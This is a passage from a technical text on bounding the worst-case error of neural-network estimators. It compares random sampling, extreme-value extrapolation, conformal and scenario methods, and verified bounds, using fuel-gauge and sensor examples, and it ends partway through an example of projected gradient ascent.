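If z and ν are uniformly distributed over their ranges, a reading lands on the spike once in a million draws on average. A sample of 63,000 misses it with probability 0.999999^63,000, or about 94%. The tester then reports an s just below 0.1, about a fiftieth of the true maximum. The statistical claim is still correct, because far less than 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the distribution has a larger error. Raising the weight from 5 million to 5 billion would increase the worst-case error to about 5,000 without changing any result in that sample.

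Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a spike like this. But the tester can't rule it out from the samples, and any method that turns s into an upper bound has to rule it out somehow. An exact verifier would find the spike however narrow it was, because the three extra ReLUs would be part of the optimisation problem.

### When the distribution is wrong

The fraction ε applies to the distribution that the tester sampled. Sidrane and colleagues warn that the safety claim no longer holds if this distribution is even slightly wrong. If real use gives every region at most c times the probability that the tester gave it, then the fraction of inputs with larger errors in real use is at most cε. But c can be enormous even when the two distributions look similar.

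Suppose an estimator has twelve noise inputs. The real noise is Gaussian, cut off at ±3 standard deviations, but the tester draws each input uniformly between those limits. Each draw is a point in a twelve-dimensional box. The region within 2.65 standard deviations of the origin fills only about 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the box, so there is a 1% chance that none of 63,000 uniform draws lands there. The real noise falls in that region about 15% of the time.

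Large errors are unlikely in that region, since the noise there is fairly small. Still, a fraction of estimates that looks negligible in the test could be one in seven in flight.

### Ten billion samples for an aircraft

In *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, Zakrzewski (2004) examined whether random sampling could replace exhaustive testing of networks for commercial aircraft. The tester sets an error limit in advance, and the network passes only if no sample's error exceeds it. The test requires N samples, with N as derived above.

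Requiring zero failures means far fewer samples are needed. Zakrzewski's patent application, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (2004), compares the zero-failure formula with a general bound that works for any number of failures. When ε and δ are both 10⁻⁹, the general bound requires about 10¹⁹ samples, which would take one processor about 317,000 years at a microsecond each. The zero-failure formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ samples, which would take under six hours.

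But aviation rules usually limit failures per flight hour, and a network may run many times an hour. At ten estimates a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per estimate. (The application gives 2.78 × 10⁻¹³, but dividing 10⁻⁹ by 36,000 gives a tenth of that.) Showing with the same confidence that a network meets this limit would require about 7 × 10¹⁴ samples, which would take about 24 years on one processor.

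Zakrzewski suggests that the requirement could be looser, because other parts of the aircraft's system may filter out a single bad estimate. If a fault required three bad estimates in a row, and these were independent, a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per estimate would be low enough. But readings a tenth of a second apart come from nearly the same state. Zakrzewski acknowledges that one failure makes the next more likely, so the real requirement lies somewhere between the two figures.

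All of these times are for samples generated by a computer. Sidrane and colleagues object that a component that has to be tested in the real world can't be sampled this way. If a self-driving car takes about a minute to produce one example of merging or turning left, 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ examples would take roughly 1,900 to 19,000 years of driving. A simulator avoids the wait, but then the claim holds only for the simulator's distribution.

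Zakrzewski replies that even a complete proof compares the network with a model of the aircraft, and that model has errors, so an extra 10⁻⁹ of statistical uncertainty would hardly matter. This is a fair defence of using sampling instead of proof, but it also weakens the case for the 10⁻⁹ figure. A tester who doesn't know the real distribution to anything like that accuracy has little reason to believe the failure rate is so small.

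### Extrapolating from the largest samples

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, provides a way to estimate e* itself from the spacing of the largest sampled errors. If these errors cluster just below some value, that value is probably close to e*.

The calculation needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution near its upper end. Suppose the fraction of draws with an error within x of e* is proportional to x^a, for some positive number a. Let s₂ be the second-largest error in the sample. Then:

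1. Given s₂, the largest error s is a random draw from the part of the distribution above s₂. The fraction above s, divided by the fraction above s₂, is therefore equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
2. By the assumption about shape, this ratio equals [(e* − s)/(e* − s₂)]^a.
3. The ratio is at most 1 − p with probability 1 − p. Solving for e* gives

e* ≤ s + (s − s₂)/[(1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1]

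For a = 1 and p = 0.01, the correction is 99 times the difference between the two largest errors. The original two-ReLU estimator satisfies the assumption with a = 1 because its error is the noise. With 63,000 samples, the two largest errors typically differ by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the upper estimate is about 0.1002, only slightly above the true maximum of 0.1.

It gives the same 0.1002 for the estimator with the spike whenever the sample misses the spike, although that estimator's true maximum is 5.1. The power law describes the errors just below 0.1 perfectly, but it does not continue to the true maximum. Checking the fit on the samples wouldn't reveal the problem, because no sample comes from the part of the distribution where the law fails.

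A similar dispute arose over CLEVER, a robustness score for image classifiers that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018. CLEVER samples the gradient of a classifier at random points near an image and uses extreme-value theory to estimate the steepest slope. It then uses this slope to estimate a lower bound on the size of the change to the image that would alter the classifier's answer. If the estimated slope is too small, the classifier looks more robust than it is.

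Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a counterexample in which a step before a sensitive network rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The output is then flat except at the jumps between levels. Random points almost never land exactly on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the same result as it would for a constant network.

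CLEVER applies only to functions with a limited slope, which rules out true jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The slope is then limited, but narrowing the ramps can make the chance of any sample landing on one as small as desired. Rounding inside a computer can accidentally have a similar effect, without any warning to the user.

In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) points out that the method takes gradients before the final stage of the classifier, where rounding to zero is a common problem. The method also samples many points around each image, so some are likely to fall outside any small region where the gradients are uninformative. The paper treats rounding layers as a separate case. These are good reasons to trust the score on an ordinary network, but Goodfellow's basic objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" still applies.

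### The scenario approach and conformal prediction

Two other methods depend less on the shape of the distribution, but they bound the probability of a large error instead of its size.

The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed for control engineering in the 2000s, replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. The ideal bound on an estimator's error is the smallest number that is at least as large as the error at every point. The scenario version checks only N sampled points, so its bound is s, the largest error among them. The theory gives the same formula as before, (1 − ε)^N = δ.

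The approach is more useful when the bound has several adjustable parts. An engineer might want a limit that rises or falls in a straight line with the fuel level, and so has two numbers to choose. Fitting two numbers to the samples leaves more room for a lucky fit, and the condition becomes

(1 − ε)^N + Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1) = δ

With 63,000 samples and 99% confidence, ε rises from 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, but the limit can be tighter at fuel levels where the estimator is more accurate. The standard theorem requires the fitting problem to be convex, which roughly means that the average of two acceptable limits is also acceptable. Straight-line limits meet this requirement for any network.

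Conformal prediction uses the errors on N calibration examples, whose true answers are known, to predict a limit for the next error. It assumes only that the calibration examples and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Each of the N + 1 errors then has the same chance of being the largest, so the next error exceeds s, the largest calibration error, with probability at most 1/(N + 1). For N = 63,000, this is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

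This is smaller than 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ because it is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn. An unlucky sample can leave a much larger fraction above s, and the earlier claim, made with 99% confidence, allows for that. Most users of conformal prediction choose a lower limit than s, such as one that the next error will stay within 95% of the time. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, they would again need about a billion examples.

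Both methods would give a correct statement about probability, but neither can detect the spike of 5.1. To bound the maximum error using a probability, a tester needs a limit on how sharply the error can change between nearby points, and a useful limit usually has to come from analysing the network itself.

### Sampled ranges inside a proof

Another option is to keep the verifier and use samples only for the part of the calculation that loses the most accuracy. In linear bound propagation, that part is the input range of each ReLU. PT-LiRPA, the method in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025), estimates these ranges by sending random inputs through the network and recording the smallest and largest value that reaches each ReLU.

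A sampled range can be narrower than the true range but never wider. If it is narrower, the two straight lines that enclose the ReLU within the sampled range may not enclose it outside that range, and the final bound may fall below the true maximum. Marzari and colleagues give two guarantees about how likely this is.

The first rests on the sample-maximum formula. For a network with m ReLUs, it requires

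ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / ln(1 − ε/m)

samples for each ReLU. With confidence 1 − δ, the final linear bound then holds for all but a fraction ε of inputs. For 2,000 ReLUs, ε = 0.001 and 99% confidence, this comes to about 24 million samples per ReLU. Even that is slightly too few, because the formula is for a maximum alone and a range has two ends. For a single range with ε = 0.001 and 99% confidence, covering both ends takes about 6,600 samples instead of 4,603.

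The second guarantee covers every input in the region, and the experiments rely on it. The method widens both ends of each range by an extreme-value correction that may fail with probability p. There are 2m ends, so all the ranges are wide enough with probability at least 1 − 2mp, and the final bound is then valid. This guarantee is weaker than soundness, and it requires the assumption about the shape of the distribution to hold at every ReLU.

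The gains are large. On seven image classifiers, with ten images each, Marzari and colleagues measured how much every pixel could change before the method could no longer certify the answer. PT-LiRPA certified changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as plain CROWN did. Against newer verifiers on three of these networks, the gain was between 1.4 and 1.9 times. They also added sampled ranges to α,β-CROWN and ran it on four problem sets from earlier verification contests:

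| Problem set | Undecided by α,β-CROWN | Undecided with sampled ranges | Total time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property on 45 networks | 0 | 0 | 26 s, 16 s |
| Two-input lattice networks | 0 | 0 | 90 s, 92 s |
| CIFAR images with uneven lighting | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s, 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s, 426 s |

In the experiments on the seven classifiers, drawing 350,000 samples at a time added less than half a second to runs of about a minute.

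The "at least 99%" confidence stated for these results is harder to accept. For a network with 1,024 ReLUs, it requires p to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁶. But in a separate test on a network at least that large, the bounds became looser than α-CROWN's once 1 − p exceeded 0.995. Unless p already refers to the whole network in that test, the gains don't seem compatible with 99% confidence.

The correction may also be too small. Marzari and colleagues print it with the exponent −a, but the derivation above gives −1/a, and the two agree only when a = 1. If a = 2, the printed correction reaches the true end of the range 96% of the time instead of 99%, and if a = 5, only 78% of the time. In their worked example, a tiny network has a true maximum output of 18.89, but applying the sampled correction directly to the output gave an upper end of 18.83. They use this case to argue for combining samples with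 linear bounds, which gave a valid limit of about 24.

On one network that an exact solver could handle, all ten of PT-LiRPA's output ranges contained the exact ranges and were tighter than α-CROWN's. But that test used a single image, and nobody could check the eight extra verdicts in the table, because the sound verifier had left those cases undecided.

Whether a combined method such as PT-LiRPA accounts for the spike depends on where the spike is in the network. If the three extra ReLUs act directly on the reading, the bound includes their effect, because the verifier uses their weights of several million. The bound will be very loose, but it will be above 5.1. Now suppose the spike passes through one more ReLU before it reaches the output. If every sample misses the spike, that ReLU receives only zeros, and its sampled range is from 0 to 0. The two most extreme samples are equal, so a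 correction based on their spacing doesn't widen the range. The verifier then treats the ReLU as constantly zero, and the bound leaves out the spike. With 350,000 samples, this would happen about 70% of the time.

### Proving a probability

Proofs can also cover part of the uncertainty set while samples cover the rest. In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) start from a standard statistical bound on a network's average error, given its average error on m test examples. They then suppose that a verifier has proved the error to be zero throughout a region of known probability. This tightens the bound, because only examples outside the region can contribute uncertainty.

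Walker and Lomuscio's explicit formula modestly reduces the allowance for bad luck. With 1,000 test examples, 99% confidence and errors scored from 0 to 1, the allowance is 0.048 without a verified region, 0.035 if the region contains 90% of the probability, and 0.034 if it contains all of it. They acknowledge that the formula isn't the best possible, since a network proved correct everywhere should need no allowance.

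For the largest error, the same idea works better if the tester samples only the part of the distribution that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose a verifier has proved that the error stays within a tolerance over 99.9% of the distribution. The tester draws 63,000 points from the remaining 0.1% and finds no error above the tolerance. With 99% confidence, the error exceeds the tolerance on at most 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ of that remainder, which is 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ of the whole distribution. Reaching this figure by sampling alone would take 63 million points. The calculation depends on knowing how much probability the verified region contains.

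One can also prove bounds on the probability itself, without using samples. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) take a network and a probability distribution for its inputs, and compute proven lower and upper bounds on the output's cumulative distribution. This function gives, for every number y, the probability that the output is at most y.

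A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, so the method handles one region at a time. For a given y, the inputs in a region that produce an output of at most y form a smaller region with flat sides. Adding up the probabilities of these smaller regions gives the probability that the output is at most y. The sum is exact if the input density is piecewise polynomial. For other densities, Kofnov and colleagues enclose the density between two simpler functions. They likewise enclose a smooth network between two ReLU networks. Finer pieces bring the two bounds as close together as desired.

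Applied to an estimator's error, such a calculation would give a proven limit on the probability that the error exceeds a tolerance. This limit would need no confidence level, because it would not depend on a random sample. For the two-ReLU estimator with the spike, the exact probability of an error above 0.1 is just under one in a million. Proving that this probability is above zero would show the engineer that such errors exist, even though they are far too rare to appear in most samples. If the probability of exceeding some tolerance were exactly zero, that would also prove that e* is at most that tolerance, provided that the error is continuous and every part of the uncertainty set has some probability.

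The method takes a lot of computation because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and the number of layers. Kofnov and colleagues tested small networks and made only one to three inputs uncertain at a time. On the one dataset whose structure they describe in full, the largest network had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. The inputs also need a bounded range, so Gaussian noise has to be cut off, as it was for the fuel gauge.

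On these small problems, the bounds could be more precise than very large samples. For a network that classifies iris flowers with one uncertain measurement, the upper and lower bounds were about 0.01 apart on average. Kofnov and colleagues compared these bounds with estimates from 100 million random samples at 8,000 points, and the estimates fell outside the bounds at an average of 1,093 points. The misses were probably tiny, since the typical sampling error with 100 million draws is at most 0.00005. They occurred largely where the distribution is almost flat and the bounds are nearly equal.

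## Why the gap widens as the number of uncertain inputs grows

The gap between the two bounds is the looseness of the proof plus the shortfall of the sampling:

u − s = (u − e*) + (e* − s)

Both parts tend to grow with the number of uncertain inputs, but for different reasons. Either can be large while the other is close to zero.

An engineer can often tell which part of the gap is larger without knowing e*. A verifier that solves an optimisation problem also returns the state and noise values at which its simplified model reaches the maximum. Running the real forward model and network at those values gives an error s′ that actually occurs. Since e* is at least s′, the proof's looseness is at most u − s′ and the sampling shortfall is at least s′ − s.

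Sidrane and colleagues did this for their aircraft fuel gauge, which has four state variables and twelve noise terms. The replayed errors were close to the verified bound and well above the largest errors found by random sampling, so most of the gap between the bound and the sampled errors came from the sampling. They also tested a network that locates a robot in a room from two noisy distance readings. That problem has only four uncertain inputs, and the bound, the replayed errors and the sampled errors were close together.

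### Twelve noise terms that have to agree

Suppose an estimator averages the readings of d sensors, and each sensor's noise is independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The estimator's error is the absolute value of the mean noise. The worst-case error is 1, reached when every noise term is 1 or every one is −1. Interval arithmetic proves an upper bound of exactly 1, so the gap between the bounds is just the amount by which the sampled lower bound falls below 1.

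The chance that a random draw comes near the maximum follows from the volume of a corner of the noise box:

1. Let aᵢ = (1 − νᵢ)/2. This is 0 when noise term i equals 1, it is 1 when the term equals −1, and it is uniform in between.
2. The mean of the noise terms is 1 − (2/d)(a₁ + … + a_d). It is at least m exactly when the a's add up to at most t = d(1 − m)/2.
3. The points whose a's add up to at most t fill one corner of the box. The corner is a triangle for d = 2 and a tetrahedron for d = 3, and in general its volume is t^d/d!, provided that t is at most 1.
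4. The opposite corner, where the mean is at most −m, has the same volume. The probability of an error of at least m is therefore 2t^d/d!.

Coming within 10% of the maximum means m = 0.9. With twelve noise terms, t = 0.6 and each corner has probability 0.6¹²/12!, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹². Hitting one of the two corners takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ draws on average.

The same formula gives the largest error a tester should expect to find with 63,000 samples, the number Sidrane and colleagues drew at each fuel level. Setting 2t¹²/12! equal to 1/63,000 gives t = 1.99 and m = 0.67. (With t above 1, the corner extends slightly outside the box, but the correction is less than 1%.) About nine testers in ten would find a largest error between 0.64 and 0.74.

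For large d, it is easier to approximate the mean of the noise terms with a bell curve. Each term has a variance of 1/3, so the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√(3d). About one draw in 63,000 lies more than 4.3 standard deviations from the centre. The largest error found is therefore about 4.3/√300 = 0.25 for d = 100, and 4.3/√3,000 = 0.08 for d = 1,000.

| Noise terms d | Largest error in 63,000 samples | Average number of samples to come within 10% of the maximum |
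|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 7,500 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 0.25 | 6 × 10⁸⁷ |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | about 10⁸⁶⁸ |

### Concentration of measure

The shrinking numbers in the middle column are a case of *concentration of measure*. A quantity that depends on many independent inputs, none of which has much influence alone, is nearly constant over almost the whole box. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, makes this precise for any function, including the error of a neural network. If changing input i alone can change the error by at most cᵢ, then the probability that the error exceeds its average by t or more is at most

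exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + c_d²))

For the mean of d noise terms, each cᵢ is 2/d, so the sum of squares is 4/d. The chance that the mean exceeds its expected value by 0.5 is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for d = 100 and 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for d = 1,000.

In the worst case the effects of all the inputs add up, but in a random draw they mostly cancel, so their combined size grows only like the square root of the sum of their squares. If each of d inputs has an effect of size c, the worst case grows like dc and a typical draw like √d × c, so the ratio grows like √d.

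This is consistent with the sample-maximum theorem, in which the required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of inputs. For d = 1,000, the tester can still say that errors above 0.08 are rare, but some of those errors are twelve times as large.

In *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?*, Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016) analyse almost the same example, the maximum of a plain sum of inputs over a box. For a 95% chance of coming within 5% of the maximum, random sampling needs 119 samples with one input, about 12 million with five and 1.1 × 10¹³ with ten. They chose the sum because it is about as easy as an optimisation problem can be. An optimiser that follows the slope solves it at once, but random sampling does not use the slope.

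### Spreading the points differently

Random points leave holes and clusters, so it seems natural to space them more evenly. Polyak and Shcherbakov compared a million random points with a million points of a Sobol sequence, a standard recipe for filling a box evenly, and with a regular grid of about the same size that stayed off the boundary:

| Inputs (= true maximum of the sum) | Regular grid | Sobol sequence | Random points |
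|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.41 | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.93 | 7.85 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 10.95 | 11.86 |

The Sobol results also depended on which points of the sequence the test used. With five inputs, keeping every 133rd point raised the largest sum to 4.87, and keeping every 128th point lowered it to 2.87.

Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, reach a similar conclusion for the general problem of landing near an unknown point. For budgets of a thousand to a million evaluations, they consider up to about ten dimensions "small" and find that evenly spread points have negligible benefit beyond that. They also show that classical estimates of random search's convergence rate are far too optimistic. Those estimates assume that a small ball around the target lies inside the box, but with many inputs much of the ball usually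 lies outside. If the target is at a corner of a box with twelve inputs, only 1/4,096 of the ball is inside.

Sampling only the corners, with each noise term set to 1 or −1 at random, works better for the averaging gauge. With twelve terms, two of the 4,096 corners give the maximum, so 63,000 draws would almost certainly include one of them. With 100 terms, corner sampling would reach about 0.43 instead of 0.25, which is still less than half the maximum.

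The error of a trained network need not peak at a corner. Roy and colleagues simulated optical networks with 32 uncertain hardware settings and compared several kinds of sampling with a targeted search, using 16,256 evaluations for each method. The search found errors 1.21 to 2.26 times as large as those from uniform sampling, and 1.19 to 2.16 times as large as those from a Sobol sequence. Sampling random corners produced errors within 10% of those from the search for only 8 of the 24 networks. In several of the worst cases the search found, the alignment settings were near the middle of their ranges.

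More samples didn't close the gap either. For four of the networks, Roy and colleagues drew 100,000 random combinations of settings, and the largest error they found was only 47% to 68% of the error found by the search. The true shortfall may be greater, because the search also gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

### Turning samples into a proof with a grid

Samples can prove an upper bound if the tester knows how fast the error can change. A *Lipschitz constant* L is a limit on this rate: moving every input by at most r changes the error by at most Lr. If every point of the uncertainty set is within r of a tested point, no error can exceed the largest tested error by more than Lr. Therefore

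s ≤ e* ≤ s + Lr

and u = s + Lr is a sound upper bound. The narrow spike that random samples missed in the previous section has a slope of 5 million, so a valid L would have to be at least about that large, and the bound would allow for the spike.

For the mean of d noise terms, L = 1, because changing each term by at most r changes the mean by at most r. Suppose we divide the range of each term into ten equal intervals and test every combination of midpoints. Every possible input is then within 0.1 of a tested point in every term. The largest error on this grid is 0.9, so u = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, which equals the true maximum.

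But with d inputs, the grid has 10^d points. At a microsecond per point, evaluating them all takes a hundredth of a second for four inputs, 12 days for twelve, and 317 years for sixteen, the number in the aircraft fuel gauge.

If the known value of L is too large, the grid needs even more points. Doubling L requires half the spacing to keep the same margin, which multiplies the number of points by 2^d, or 4,096 for twelve inputs. If the value of L is too small, the bound may not be sound. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a case in which three existing tools slightly underestimated the constant for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

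Several papers use the grid argument for neural networks. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves that a grid search finds a network's minimum to within a known margin, using a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Bemporad applies the argument to regression error. The constant for the error is at most the sum of the constants for the true function and the network. An optimiser that eventually visits every part of the set must therefore come within any chosen margin of e*. The theorem guarantees that a finite number of steps is enough but doesn't give that number.

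An adaptive method can skip regions where the error is clearly too small to matter. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, work out how much this saves. Write g(x) for the error at x. The number of evaluations needed to find the maximum and prove it to within a margin η is roughly proportional to

∫ dx / (e* − g(x) + η)^d

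A few widely spaced points are enough where the error is far below its maximum, because the denominator is large there, but the points have to be about η/L apart where the error is close to the maximum. In the worst case, the total number of points is about (L/η)^d, the same as for a plain grid.

If an estimator has the same error everywhere, a single test finds the maximum. But according to the formula, proving that no other input has a larger error takes the full grid. Bachoc and colleagues point out that flatter functions are easier to maximise but harder to certify. Their result applies to methods that use only L and the function's values at tested points. A neural network verifier also uses the weights, so it can often do much better.

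### How looseness builds up in a proof

Reading the weights removes the need for a grid, but relaxation errors also grow with the number of inputs. Take a ReLU in the first layer whose input is the weighted sum

a = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d

where each xᵢ lies between −r and r. The range of a extends r(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) to either side of zero. At a = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the straight line that bounds it from above allows half of that distance. Every extra input with a nonzero weight therefore raises the line, and so does a larger r.

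Most ReLUs also add a constant to the sum, which can keep them always on or always off. With more inputs and wider ranges, more ReLUs are *unstable*, meaning that their input can be positive or negative, and the bound on each unstable ReLU is looser.

These errors add up across the network. For a network with one hidden layer, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations*, prove that the total relaxation error is at most

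|c₁|h₁ + … + |c_n|h_n

where hᵢ is the upper end of the i-th ReLU's input range and cᵢ is the weight on its output. They also give a tighter version that falls as the uncertainty set shrinks.

A sum of separate allowances is pessimistic because different ReLUs usually reach their extremes at different inputs. Consider an error of

(|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/4

with both inputs between −1 and 1. A network can compute each absolute value with two ReLUs, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Each absolute value can reach 2, and linear bounds give an upper bound of (2 + 2)/4 = 1. But x₁ + x₂ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then x₁ − x₂ is 0. The true maximum is 1/2.

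The same construction extends to d inputs. It uses d sums, each combining all d inputs with its own pattern of plus and minus signs, where any two patterns agree in exactly half the places. The function is the average absolute value of these sums, divided by d. Each sum can reach d, so linear bounds always give u = 1. But because any two patterns agree in half the places, the squares of the sums add up to d(x₁² + … + x_d²), which is at most d². The average absolute value is therefore at most √d, so the true maximum of the function is at most 1/√d.

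For 16, 64 and 256 inputs, suitable patterns reach this limit exactly, so the true maxima are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the verified bound is 4, 8 and 16 times too large, respectively. Sampling does better here than it did for the averaging gauge, because with many inputs an average random point has about 46% of the maximum error.

Roy and colleagues measured how a proof loosens as the set widens. They bounded the error of two networks over all 32 hardware settings using Taylor models, which enclose a function between a polynomial and a remainder term. They then scaled every range by the same factor:

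| Width of each range, as a fraction of the full tolerance | Proven bound ÷ largest error found |
|---|---|
| up to 0.005 | 1.01–1.09 |
| 0.01 | 2.03–2.46 |
| 1 | 6 × 10⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁸ |

The search underestimates e* by an unknown amount, but this can hardly explain a factor of several hundred million. Roy and colleagues could not tell how much of the growth comes from this kind of proof and how much from the networks' real nonlinearity. Modern ReLU verifiers use other relaxations, so the figures don't directly apply to them.

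### Why splitting gets expensive

Branch and bound tightens a loose upper bound by dividing the input set, but cutting each of d input ranges in half produces 2^d boxes. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* describes a method that splits this way and puts its limit at about ten inputs under favourable conditions. For an image of 784 pixels, one round of cuts would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

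A verifier can split on the signs of the ReLUs instead, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ sign patterns. Splitting on a few well-chosen ReLUs takes less computation. However, Anderson and colleagues prove that finding the ones that leave the least relaxation error is NP-hard.

The number of inputs limits how many of the 2ⁿ sign patterns can occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU changes sign along a line if there are two inputs, or along a flat surface if there are more. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, each with one sign pattern. A hundred ReLUs can produce at most 5,051 patterns with two inputs, and at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ with twelve. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that brute-force enumeration is close to the best possible in how its running time depends on the number of inputs, even for a single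 hidden layer in which each ReLU has only a few nonzero weights.

### When the gap stays small

A large number of uncertain inputs does not widen the gap if only a few of them matter. Polyak and Shcherbakov show that if the quantity to maximise depends on a single input, the best of 59 random samples comes within 10% of the maximum with 95% probability, however many dimensions the box has. Likewise, in McDiarmid's inequality, an input with a tiny cᵢ adds almost nothing to the sum of squares. Inputs that always move together also count as one.

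Roy and colleagues tried this by giving all four optical layers of their networks the same eight settings, which reduced the number of uncertain inputs from 32 to eight. The searched error was then 1.07 to 1.44 times the largest of 200 random errors, a smaller ratio than with independent layers. On two of their tasks, the searched error hardly changed, while the random errors increased and came closer to it. They caution that tying the settings also changes the set itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

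Sampling also works well if the error is near its maximum over a large region. For the fuel gauge stuck at 25 litres, a tenth of all fuel levels give an error within 10% of the maximum. If all levels are equally likely, 29 samples include at least one of these with 95% probability, and adding a thousand noise terms would not change that.

A smaller uncertainty set tightens the proven upper bound because fewer ReLUs are unstable, and it tightens the sampled lower bound because the error varies less between tested points. When Roy and colleagues cut all 32 ranges to a quarter of their width, the searched error was 1.04 to 1.31 times the largest of 200 random errors, compared with 1.43 to 2.36 times at full width. Between a quarter and twice the full width, the searched error grew by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1, while the average random error grew by a factor of at most 1.75. A tester who looked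 only at the average would therefore underestimate the effect of wider tolerances on the worst-case error.

### Does a corner that almost never occurs matter?

If the twelve noise terms of the averaging gauge are independent, an error above 0.9 occurs about once in 1.1 × 10¹¹ estimates, or about once in 350 years at ten estimates a second. An engineer could reasonably object to adding a sensor or rejecting a network because of an error this rare.

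Marzari and colleagues make this objection to worst-case verification in general, arguing that a single bad input, such as an image with one altered pixel, invalidates a whole region just as a large cluster would. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) likewise argues that worst-case bounds can be unnecessarily loose when the noise is random, and bounds the probability of a wrong answer instead. Anderson and colleagues reply that a worst-case certificate is more general because it also covers random inputs from the same set. That is true, but it helps only if the network passes. The objection still applies when u is above the tolerance only because of one corner.

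The objection is a good one for independent noise, but it depends on that independence because the 350 years come from multiplying twelve small probabilities together. Suppose that once in a million estimates, a fault in a shared power supply gives all twelve noise terms the same random value between −1 and 1. A tenth of these faults produce an error above 0.9, so an error that large would occur once in ten million estimates, or about every twelve days. Adding more sensors on the same supply would not make it rarer.

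Drift causes a different problem because it lasts. If sensors from one batch age in the same direction, the noise moves towards a corner and stays there, and every later estimate is wrong. Manufacturing errors also last. Roy and colleagues point out that a finished device sits at one fixed point in its tolerance box, which is unknown rather than random. An attacker who tampers with the sensors can choose the corner, so its probability under random noise is irrelevant.

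Some safety rules accept a percentile instead of a maximum. Nuclear safety analysis commonly uses the largest result of 59 random computer runs as a limit, because with 95% confidence it covers at least 95% of the distribution. Roy and colleagues applied this test to networks that predict the pressure in a heat exchanger, with an illustrative error limit of 1% of the mean pressure. Eleven networks passed, and none of them exceeded the error limit on any of 1,000 random combinations of settings. But for each of the eleven, a targeted search found a combination within tolerance that exceeded it. The percentile claim was correct, but the network's error would still be over the limit on a device with those settings.

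If the noise terms are known to be independent, a better-shaped uncertainty set can exclude the least plausible corners. A box that limits each of twelve Gaussian noise terms to within three standard deviations of its mean contains 96.8% of the probability, and its corners are 10.4 standard deviations from the centre. A ball containing the same probability has a radius of only 4.7. The mean of the twelve terms can reach 3 standard deviations in the box but only 1.4 in the ball, so replacing the box with the ball would more than halve the averaging gauge's worst-case error. A shared fault or a steady drift could still push the noise outside the ball, where the smaller bound would not apply.

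## Directed search: an engine sensor tested by noise, attack and proof

Random sampling does not use the slope of the error, although this slope is quick to compute for a neural network. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training to work out how to adjust the weights, can also compute the rate at which the estimation error changes with each state variable and noise value. A directed search uses these rates, or the errors at points it has already tried, to choose the next point.

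### Climbing the error

The most common directed search is *projected gradient ascent*. Most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, and many call it an attack, because researchers first used it to fool image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Choose a starting state and noise value in the uncertainty set.
2. Compute the error there and its gradient, which is the list of its rates of change with respect to each input.
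3. Move every input a fixed distance in whichever direction raises the error.
4. If an input has left its range, put it back at the nearest end. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the largest error seen.

Written as a formula, with step size λ, one round is

x_new = Proj(x + λ · sign(∇e(x)))

Some versions use the gradient itself instead of its sign, so inputs with a steeper slope move further.

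The car's fuel gauge shows the method at work. Its reading is z + 4w + ν, for z litres of fuel, a slope w and noise ν, and its worst-case error is 5 litres. Start with 20 litres, an almost level road and a little noise, and take steps of 0.5:

| Step | Slope w | Noise ν | Error (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 (cut back from 1.1) | 0.8 | 4.8 |
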